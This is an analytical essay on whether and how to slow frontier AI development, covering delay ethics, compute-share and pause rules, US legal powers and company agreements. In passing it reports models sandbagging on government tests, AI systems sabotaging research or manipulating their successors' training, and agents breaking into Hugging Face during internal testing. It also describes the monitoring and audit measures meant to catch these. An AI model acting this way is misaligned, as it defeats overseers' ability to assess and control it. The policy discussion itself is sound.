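The right value of m depends on an ethical choice. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of existing people matter, so m is the share of them who die during the year. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people matter too. Deaths during the wait are still bad, but they destroy only a tiny share of the value at stake, so m is close to the yearly risk of extinction.

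Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) considered delay from the impersonal view. Bostrom later summarised the paper as showing that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. If a good future would last ten million years and each year were equally valuable, starting a year late would lose one ten-millionth of its value. At P = 20 percent, lowering the risk by less than 0.00001 percentage points would make up for that loss.

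In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes the person-affecting view and assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch raises life expectancy as long as the risk of death is below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). This limit depends on radical life extension, and would fall to 33 percent if a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years.

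If people can wait for safety research, the best launch date depends on how fast that research lowers the risk. The table shows some of Bostrom's results and the risk remaining at launch, which follows from his formula for cases where waiting is beneficial.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Risk at launch after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
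| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

The recommended waits are longest when safety research is fairly slow. Very slow research gives people little reason to wait, and very fast research soon removes most of the risk. But the results for slow research can change completely with small changes in values. If research removes 1 percent of the risk a year and the risk starts at 50 percent, the best choice in Bostrom's basic model is to launch at once. If people value each year 3 percent less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, it is again best to launch at once.

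Carlsmith objects that Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5 percent is too high. He uses 0.75 percent, or 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, but says he has not fully worked out why the figures differ. The difference seems to come from ageing. About 0.75 percent of people alive today will die this year, but in twenty years the survivors will be older and will die at a higher rate. Bostrom's 2.5 percent is the constant rate that gives people 40 more years on average. Carlsmith's figure is better for a delay of a year or two, so Bostrom's model overstates how many living people would die during a short delay by a factor of about three.

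The correction matters most when research makes slow, steady progress. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, waiting is worthwhile under Carlsmith's death rate until the risk falls to about 6 percent, rather than 19 percent. The true stopping point would be somewhat higher after a long wait, because the people waiting would have grown older.

The person-affecting premise has drawn strong criticism. One reader of Bostrom's paper objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible one. Another reader defended the focus on living people by pointing to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not rate human extinction as uniquely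 bad. The first reader answered that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste.

The behaviour of governments and families shows that people care less about distant generations than about themselves, but not that they don't care at all. Carlsmith calls leaving future people out a glaring moral omission. He also notes that hardly anyone organises their life around surviving until superintelligence arrives, although Bostrom's model suggests they should.

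This dispute matters less for a pause of a year or two than its intensity suggests. If the risk is 20 percent, even someone who counts only people alive today should accept a year's delay that lowers it by one percentage point. The two views disagree about delays of decades, and about how much risk to accept when the delay ends. Binder warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity should. Spreading safety methods might then fail to reduce existential risk, because such actors could respond to safer AI by launching it sooner.

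### Whether faster growth makes people safer

In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones studies how long a planner should keep using AI that raises economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer.

Suppose AI would make everyone ten times richer. If this made life 40 percent better, people would break even at a 29 percent risk of death (1 − 1/1.4). If it made life only 5 percent better, they would break even at about 5 percent. Longer lives would raise the break-even risk, since another healthy year can be worth a great deal even to someone who has all the goods they want. If AI also doubled how long people had left to live, the break-even risk in the second case would rise from 5 to 52 percent. Jones likewise finds that people should tolerate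 far more risk if AI lowers mortality.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Existential Risk and Growth" (2020) argues for faster economic growth on grounds of safety rather than the enjoyment of wealth. Richer societies spend more on safety because they value further consumption less but still value their lives. On this view, humanity can already build technologies that might destroy it but is not yet rich enough to protect itself well. Faster growth shortens this dangerous period and can improve long-run survival even if it raises the risk at first.

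Suppose the danger is 0.1 percent a year until people are four times as rich. At 2 percent annual growth, that takes 69 years and the total risk is 6.7 percent. At 4 percent, it takes half as long and the total risk is 3.4 percent. If the danger is instead a step risk, which comes with each new invention, faster growth does not reduce the total, because both paths pass through the same inventions. According to Gan, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also distinguish these two kinds of risk in their 2026 work.

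The argument is a good reason to count the background danger against delay, but a weaker reason to hurry through an AI takeoff, where much of the risk comes from the advances themselves and safety researchers need time to reduce it. The same preference for safety can support slower growth. Jones found in an earlier paper, "Life and Growth" (2016), that it can be best for a rich society to restrain growth or redirect innovation towards saving lives.

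### The case against slowing down

Bostrom makes the starkest moral case against delay. In reply to those who say that superintelligence would kill everyone, he writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", meaning that disease and old age will kill everyone now alive unless something stops them. IFP objects more moderately that a decision to slow AI "should not be taken lightly" because it could mean less growth and fewer cures. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who also wrote IFP's proposals, say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides", especially if governments regulate badly.

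Bostrom describes several ways a pause could go wrong:

- Badly written rules could absorb effort in paperwork while leaving the real danger untouched.
- An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, where it would get less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work.
- A recession caused by the pause could make people see the world as a fight over limited resources.
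- The apparatus that enforces a pause could push society in a totalitarian direction.

A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, people could find a reason to wait a little longer. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting. Competition makes this less likely, so he worries about it most when one dominant developer or an international body controls the timing.

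The test for one more year can show how serious the danger of a permanent pause is, if m stands for the chance that the pause never ends and a permanent ban forfeits all the value. A pause that would lower the risk from 20 to 15 percent is harmful if it has more than a 6 percent chance of becoming permanent. A pause that would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, as in Gan's scenario, is worthwhile unless that chance is more than 58 percent. This helps explain why people who think the risk is low worry so much about a pause that never ends.

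Carlsmith agrees that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he expects real restraint to be too imperfect to last forever. His main reply to opponents of restraint is that anyone who accepts that humanity might need more time to survive, but still rejects slowing down, has in effect decided that if we do need more time, "our plan is to die". He thinks a delay needs to lower the risk by only 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year to be worthwhile, and that this would be quite easy for at least a few years. His estimate of the gain is a judgment, made on the assumption that governments can start and stop a slowdown sensibly.

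In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's paper altogether. He reads it as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Bostrom does recommend speed in the early stages, but also a pause before full deployment, and he says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

### Pausing when it isn't needed

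Bostrom warns that a needless pause could use up political support for a later one. As an illustration, suppose that a well-timed pause would lower the risk by 35 percentage points, and that governments are 40 percent likely to adopt it. If an earlier pause that seemed pointless cut that chance to 20 percent, the expected risk reduction from the later pause would fall from 14 points to 7. The early pause would have to lower the risk by more than 7 points itself to be worthwhile. Nobody has measured how one pause affects support for the next, and an early pause that went well could make a later one more likely.

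Doing nothing can also lead to bad policy. IFP expects that if serious harm occurs before governments are prepared, politicians and the public will demand quick action and may choose crude measures such as a ban on data centres. Fist and colleagues therefore recommend preparations that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger turns out to be small.

Governments could lower the chance of a needless pause by making any pause depend on evidence. Bostrom models periodic safety tests that a dangerous system usually fails and a safe one usually passes. In one scenario, the tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers launch sooner when a system keeps passing. The average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. In another, the tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years, and the risk falls from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. Governments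 would probably also find a pause after a failed test easier to defend than one that began on a preset date.

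## Rules one government can impose on its own developers

A government that thinks a delay is worthwhile can start by regulating the companies in its own territory, which doesn't require another country's cooperation. A rule that covers all of them also eases the race at home. If every US company has to hold back equally, none falls behind another by obeying. Foreign developers don't have to obey, which limits how far such a rule can go.

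### Why a common rule eases the race at home

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition to the takeoff model. Three equal companies each choose how much of their compute to use for capability research. Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three have, but each company counts only its own loss.

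Gan asks how much a month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard, H, before a company accepts it. If the three companies decided together, they would accept a month that lowered H by at least 0.0025, which matches the rate at which they discount future profits. A company deciding alone ignores two thirds of the damage, so it requires a reduction three times as large, or 0.0075. The prize raises the required reduction to 0.083, because a company that waits alone may lose the prize to a rival.

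A common rule makes all three companies finish later without changing any company's chance of winning, so the prize for winning no longer affects the choice of pace. Under the common rule that would serve the three companies best, takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18. If only one company slows to that pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less.

Rules about safety alone don't reduce what each company gains by speeding up. If every company had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With a common limit on speed, it would fall to about 4 percent.

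These figures come from Gan's assumptions, not from measurements of real companies. Gan set the strength of the prize so that the companies would race at the assumed full speed, which guaranteed that the prize would be powerful. The 69-month figure also does not account for other countries. When Gan adds a foreign follower, a US industry moving that slowly loses its lead after about 13.6 months.

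### A temporary pause

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published four options for the US government. It suggests starting with the simplest and moving to the more demanding ones as the government learns how to run them.

The simplest rule is a temporary pause in which companies use their compute only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. Auditors inside the companies would check that they use no compute to train or improve models. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers might be enough.

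A company could generate training data before the pause and use it afterwards. During the pause, its staff could also keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. Neither would let the company train a new frontier model during the pause, so development would stop at whatever level it had reached.

The main weakness of the pause is that it also denies compute to safety research. The AI Futures Project would like to allow it some, but a regulator would then have to distinguish safety research from capability research, and much work mixes the two. The project therefore treats the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

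### Minimum shares of compute

A government could also let development continue slowly by limiting how companies use their compute. For example, it could require them to use at least 70 percent for outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's scenario, a company developing at full speed gives customers only 45 percent, so under this rule customers would get more compute and companies could keep earning money from selling it.

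If quadrupling compute doubles the speed of capability research, cutting that research from 50 to 5 percent of a company's compute makes it about 3.2 times slower. The slowdown is the same for large and small companies, so the leader stays ahead, whereas it would lose its lead under a cap on the absolute amount of compute.

Auditors would check that the compute a company reports as serving customers is used for that. A company might cheat by having an outside firm use the company's model to generate training data, then buying that data. It could also train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both.

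Checking the share of compute used for safety is harder because safety research overlaps with capability research. One proposed solution is to make companies publish the code and results from this work. A company that used the compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with every competitor. Gan's model of three companies supports this reasoning. In the model, if all capability findings became public at once, no company could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace set by the best common rule.

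But publication also lets foreign developers read the results. Companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to the models that matter. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a 5 percent safety share and letting auditors approve exceptions for sensitive code. The government would raise the share to 25 percent once the arrangement produced useful safety work without much progress in capabilities. Even then, the group assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so research would be about 2.2 times slower instead of 3.2.

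The government would test the companies' internal models to see whether the shares were working, and adjust the shares based on the results. Companies could train their models to do badly on the tests. To counter this, testers could give a model extra training on the tested tasks, which tends to bring out hidden ability. They could also search company records for signs that models had been trained to do badly.

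A government could also raise safety's share of compute without slowing development, by taking the compute from customers. Gan compares how much service customers lose this way with how much they lose when the compute comes from capability research. Cutting capability research delays the better models and extra compute that customers may get once takeoff ends. In the main scenario, customers still lose less service from that delay if they would receive less than about 64 percent of a company's compute after takeoff. If they would receive more, they lose less by giving up compute during takeoff.

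### Older models for AI research

Another option is to limit which AI models companies can use for their research. In the AI Futures Project's example, they could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, though they could still develop and sell newer ones.

This rule slows development most when models are improving fastest. On Gan's full-speed path, research with a nine-month-old model would be about a third slower at month 9 and 85 percent slower at month 18. The rule would slow that path, so the real difference would be smaller, but most of the delay would still come late.

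The AI Futures Project sees several advantages in this rule. AI systems would take longer to become capable of sabotaging research or of shaping their successors to share their goals. The public would get to use new models before companies used them for research. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development might also accept the rule, because it would hardly slow development if they were right.

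Auditors would have to review the models' work and decide which of it counts as AI research. Exceptions for safety research and monitoring would be useful, but a company could disguise capability work as either. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that it is hard to say when training ends. Companies often keep adjusting a model after its first release, so they could try to backdate a new model. The reader also feared that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on how well the models were aligned.

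### A limit on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project prefers to regulate risk directly. Several outside organisations would have the same access to a company as its employees and estimate the probability that its work causes an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and enforce a limit, such as 1 percent a month.

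A company that found a safer way to work could then stay within the limit without slowing down. It might withdraw a model that had tried to manipulate its successor's training, or pay for closer monitoring. Companies might even agree to use designs that need ten times as much compute but are easier to control, since this would lower each company's assessed risk. Compute minimums do not give companies this incentive to be careful.

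The 1 percent figure follows from the group's estimate of a 40 percent total risk under regulation. That risk corresponds to an H of 0.511, which allows each of three companies an average of 0.95 percent a month over eighteen months. If the rule stretched takeoff to thirty months, the average would have to fall to 0.57 percent. The limit could be looser near the end, because the first months should be safer than average.

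A rule based on risk estimates would depend on the assessors. The outside assessments that companies already allow, such as METR's, don't put numbers on the risk. Companies would press assessors for favourable estimates, much as drivers press car inspectors, and nobody could prove that a low estimate was wrong. A government could also use a biased estimate to punish a company it disliked. A rule about compute shares would be harder to abuse in this way, because a company either meets its minimum share or doesn't.

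A limit on near-term risk also gives companies little reason to do research that pays off years later, as the AI Futures Project admits. The project considers a well-run limit the best of its options but warns that a bad one could displace simpler rules that are harder to game.

Gan points out that a risk limit makes planning difficult, because the time needed to meet it depends on how productive safety research is. Under compute minimums, development time is fixed and the remaining risk varies instead. In Gan's scenario, a risk limit that delays development by 12 months at the assumed productivity delays it by 25 months if research is half as productive, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government that imposed such a limit to use up a one-year lead might have to drop the limit or let a rival overtake.

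### Which months the rules buy

Fixed compute shares add most of their delay while models are still fairly weak. Gan's version of the minimums adds twelve months to takeoff, but by Gan's equations, about eleven of those months fall in the lower half of the capability range and less than one in the upper half. Growing compute and better research models speed up the late stages even when the share stays the same.

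The AI Futures Project sees the timing of the slowdown as a drawback of compute shares. It cares most about slowing development late in takeoff, when mistakes are more dangerous and researchers have better AI help. A risk limit delays development mainly in that period, because it has little effect while the models are safe.

In Gan's scenario, time bought early is usually worth more than time bought later, because researchers' results protect every later model. The case for buying time early is stronger when a foreign rival keeps developing, because where the leader slows down also affects how dangerous the rival becomes.

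### When a foreign rival keeps racing

Gan applies the rules to a leading country whose follower is six months behind, develops at full speed and learns half as much about safety each month. The table gives the probability that a catastrophe starts in either country. The main columns assume that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes takeoff, for example because it can then protect the world. The last column instead counts each country's danger until that country completes takeoff.

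| Rule in the leading country | Total risk | Starting with the leader | Starting with the follower | Total if danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, both race | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Twelve-month pause, freed compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Twelve-month pause, freed compute to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
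| 70% for customers, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Older models for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Limit on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The risk limit lowers the leading country's own risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule about older models lowers it to 68 percent. But both rules raise the total risk, including the follower's. They make the leader wait near the top of the capability range while the follower catches up and develops very dangerous systems with much less safety knowledge. The follower's part of the cumulative hazard rises from about 0.2 in the race to 0.9 under the rule about older models and roughly 2.5 under the risk limit.

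Compute minimums avoid much of this because the leader spends most of the delay at lower levels, so the follower has less to copy and stays weaker for longer. The larger safety share also helps. If a limit on capability research leaves safety at its usual 5 percent, the best setting that keeps the leader ahead lowers the total risk only to 57 percent.

The result for the risk limit depends on how companies comply. Gan assumes that they develop at full speed until they reach the limit, then slow down just enough to stay within it and move the freed compute into safety research. A company that saw the limit coming could do more safety research at the start. A regulator could encourage this by combining the risk limit with an early safety minimum, so that companies have more protection by the time the limit starts to slow them.

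The result also depends on when the danger ends. If the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes, the total risk is 99 percent with or without the limit, so the limit is nearly useless rather than harmful. Compute minimums lower the risk to 86 percent, which is still far from safe.

The AI Futures Project believes that domestic rules are worth having even if China doesn't follow them. Slower US companies would leave Chinese ones less to copy or steal. They could also use the time to improve their security, which is too weak to keep out a determined state's intelligence services. A US company that raced to superhuman AI might soon lose it to China, so a slower company could end up with a longer lead. The table accounts for China having less to copy, but not for better security or a Chinese decision to slow down too, both of which would improve the results of domestic rules. In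 a separate calculation, Gan assumes that better security halves the rate at which the follower copies the leader. The leader can then pause for about fifteen months instead of twelve, and the total risk after a pause devoted to safety falls from 29 to 18 percent.

### Setting thresholds first

IFP proposes that the government work out which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them, before slowing anything down. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to other work, such as serving customers, building applications, or making AI and society safer.

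These are also the main uses of compute under the AI Futures Project's minimums, but IFP would wait for evidence of danger before acting and doesn't specify how much compute a company must move. IFP thinks capabilities might still improve much faster under its approach than they do today. It also hopes people who disagree about how fast AI will develop can agree on thresholds, since those who expect slow progress would not expect companies to reach them.

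IFP sets five conditions for any measure adopted now. One is that it should be worthwhile even if the danger proves small. It should also

- cover only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage
- not create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would set the thresholds. IFP wants it to work with the companies and outside experts to write guidelines on how much human oversight automated research needs, which lines of research are less risky, and what happens when a company crosses a threshold. The guidelines would also cover how to move researchers and compute without ruining the company. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI and a staff of 184, and expects that managing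 a real emergency would take much more.

The guidelines would be nonbinding, and crossing a threshold would only lead the government to consider moving resources. A false alarm would therefore do little harm, but deliberation could use up the months in which delay is most useful. IFP itself warns that AI research could accelerate with little notice. Officials who started deliberating in the last three months of Gan's full-speed takeoff would probably act too late.

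The AI Futures Project also ties strong measures to a threshold, but a specific one: they would start when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Some members would start aggressive pacing now, and all want the government to try milder rules immediately, especially a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent. A trial would show whether auditors can do the job before anything depends on their work.

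### Powers that exist in the United States

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could make AI companies slow down today with almost no preparation, though some of the project's proposals may need Congress's approval. Existing law probably doesn't give the government that power.

The government can control who uses a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain export licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so within days it ended public access to both models worldwide.

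An export rule doesn't directly stop a company from training a stronger model or using it internally. Woodward and Rogoyski criticise regulators for concentrating on public release even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Export rules could slow research indirectly. The law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States as an export, so a company might need licences for its own foreign researchers.

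*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists several precedents for restricting research. Arms export regulations held back private work on encryption until 1996. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies order inventors to keep a patent application secret if it affects national security. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted nuclear information, and a 1954 act let private companies use some of it for a civilian industry. These cases show that Congress can restrict research it considers dangerous, but most of the laws concern secrets and exports rather than the speed of development.

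The Defense Production Act is the law people most often suggest for controlling AI companies directly. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that it is a poor fit because Congress wrote it to secure the supply of critical materials for defence. In this view, no agency may restrict access to frontier models or classify AI research unless Congress clearly gives it the power. Agencies can regulate particular uses, such as AI in aircraft or medical devices.

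A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog similarly objected that the act lets the government push factories to produce more, so using it to make data centres do less would reverse its purpose. The reader also doubted that courts would accept the president's emergency economic powers as a basis, since the Supreme Court had recently refused to let the president use them for tariffs. Another reader replied that the executive had already pressured AI companies in 2026 without clear legal authority. A government may well act this way in an emergency, but a company could challenge the order in court and a judge could suspend it, which makes it a weak basis for a year-long slowdown.

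### What would need new legislation

Compulsory audits probably need a new law. METR has had employee-like access at Anthropic, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily and could withdraw it if the findings became inconvenient. Readers of the blog compared this with banking, where the law gives examiners access that a bank can't refuse. All four options depend on auditors or assessors that a company can't dismiss.

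The laws and bills so far are mostly about disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). IFP points out that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated AI research, and that neither would have made OpenAI reveal the Hugging Face break-in.

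Three federal bills would go further, though Congress had not passed any of them when IFP reviewed them:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can substantially speed up or automate AI research.
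- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report dangers to the public or violations of the law.

None of the provisions that IFP describes would limit how fast a company develops AI, although the FRONTIER Act also contains wider regulation that IFP doesn't discuss. The bills would still help a government enforce a later limit, because it can't act on a threshold without knowing that a company has crossed it, and auditors are more likely to find violations if employees can safely talk to them.

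A law that limits AI development could take years. The reader who doubted the existing powers estimated four to six years from the start of the process until a rule could be enforced, including 12 to 24 months for an agency to write it. By then, AI might already have automated software engineering, if the AI Futures Project's estimates are right. Congress can move faster after a disaster. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting about eight months after Enron collapsed, and another reader noted that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. A bill drafted before a crisis is more likely to be careful.

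### Powers elsewhere

Few governments besides those of the United States and China have a frontier developer to slow down. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. They argue that both governments have shown they can decide which other countries use their models.

The European Union can act on models that companies offer in its market. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The risk of losing a large market could give a US developer a reason to be careful. But the developer could accept the loss, or keep a new model out of Europe and continue using it for research at home.

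## Restraint agreed among companies

A law limiting AI development could take years to pass, so some people hope the companies will agree to slow down without one. An agreement would need few signatures because only a few companies train the most capable models. But those companies compete with each other, and US law forbids many agreements between competitors to limit or slow production. By early December 2026, several of their leaders had said they wanted a slower pace, but the companies had announced no joint limit.

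### What an agreement needs

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, who pause similar work. The developers then study the capability, add safeguards, and resume once they meet a safety threshold.

An agreement of this kind needs a trigger, a limit, a way to check compliance and a response to cheating. A failed test is a clearer trigger than a promise to slow down when AI becomes dangerous, although a company can avoid failing by choosing easy tests. The limit has to cover more than large new training runs, because otherwise a company can use the same chips to improve a model it already has.

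Compliance is hard to check because companies can hide new capabilities from each other, which gives each a reason to cheat. Responding to cheating is also hard. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back because it expects the other to race if it doesn't, but carrying out that threat ends the restraint. Alaga and Schuett consider public pressure, contracts, a shared auditor and legal requirements as ways to make developers pause. A contract could include a financial penalty, but US courts generally won't enforce a contract that itself breaks antitrust law.

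### What the employees asked for

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wanted the US government to support international work on the tools for pacing AI development. They did not say when anyone should use those tools, and they did not ask their companies to agree to restraint.

Many signatories are senior enough to influence what their companies do. They include Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

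The signatories disagree about what to do next. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the mechanisms should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely hard and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies want the option to slow down, but much weaker evidence that they would support using it.

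### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei proposed a more specific plan. As a first step, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its models' alignment during training.

The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The law firm Holland & Knight describes one form this could take. If a model could exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain specified alignment certifications before developing or deploying it further. Amodei also suggested limits on the compute used in training, the kinds of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

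The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement is a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

The steps don't have to happen in order, but the first supports the others because the evaluators can check whether a company is keeping its promises. Companies can take the first step without consulting their competitors. Amodei also wanted companies to start working on common standards while governments prepared laws, according to a passage quoted by The Indian Express.

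Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Other leaders offered only general support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but named no policy. He later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about dangers that arise inside the companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

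### What the companies have carried out

The first step has begun at Anthropic. By October 15, six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Evaluators in the lowest of three access tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

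These terms were contested. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls the original promises excellent but says neither company has delivered full employee-like access.

In a separate study, METR, an outside group, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the ability of the company's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Companies that agreed to limit their pace would need estimates like this to know whether they were complying.

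But METR's researchers disagreed about some of the findings, and Anthropic's redactions prevented them from publishing more detailed estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Any agreement among rivals would face this problem, though a shared auditor could reduce it by telling the other companies only whether each company kept the limit.

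The second step has produced no joint limit, so Anthropic has adopted its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

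Häggström (2026) wants development to stop altogether, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* he calls a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, follow once AI begins to drive its own improvement. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The longer waits could reach the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. But both totals are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

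Outsiders also can't easily confirm that Anthropic is restraining itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knew when it had planned to begin pretraining its next model, and that the company itself decides what counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. The article does offer some evidence that pretraining was delayed, since Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk. METR's staff may be able to check whether Anthropic follows the 14-day rule if they can see what researchers use each model for.

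### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking into systems in unintended ways
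- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and other technology companies attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might make sense to make the measures law later.

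The accord extends part of Amodei's first step to more companies, but a company could satisfy it with an auditor who visits only occasionally. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single way to test models. Two companies could therefore comply while meeting very different standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as companies pressing ahead and policing themselves.

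The accord could still make slowing down easier later. A company with working controls is more likely to notice that a model is dangerous, and rivals can use the regular meetings to work out common tests. The table shows how close each arrangement comes to a complete agreement.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Limit | Check | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing (a proposal) | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | All members pause certain research | Agreed tests, possibly a shared auditor | From public pressure to legal penalties |
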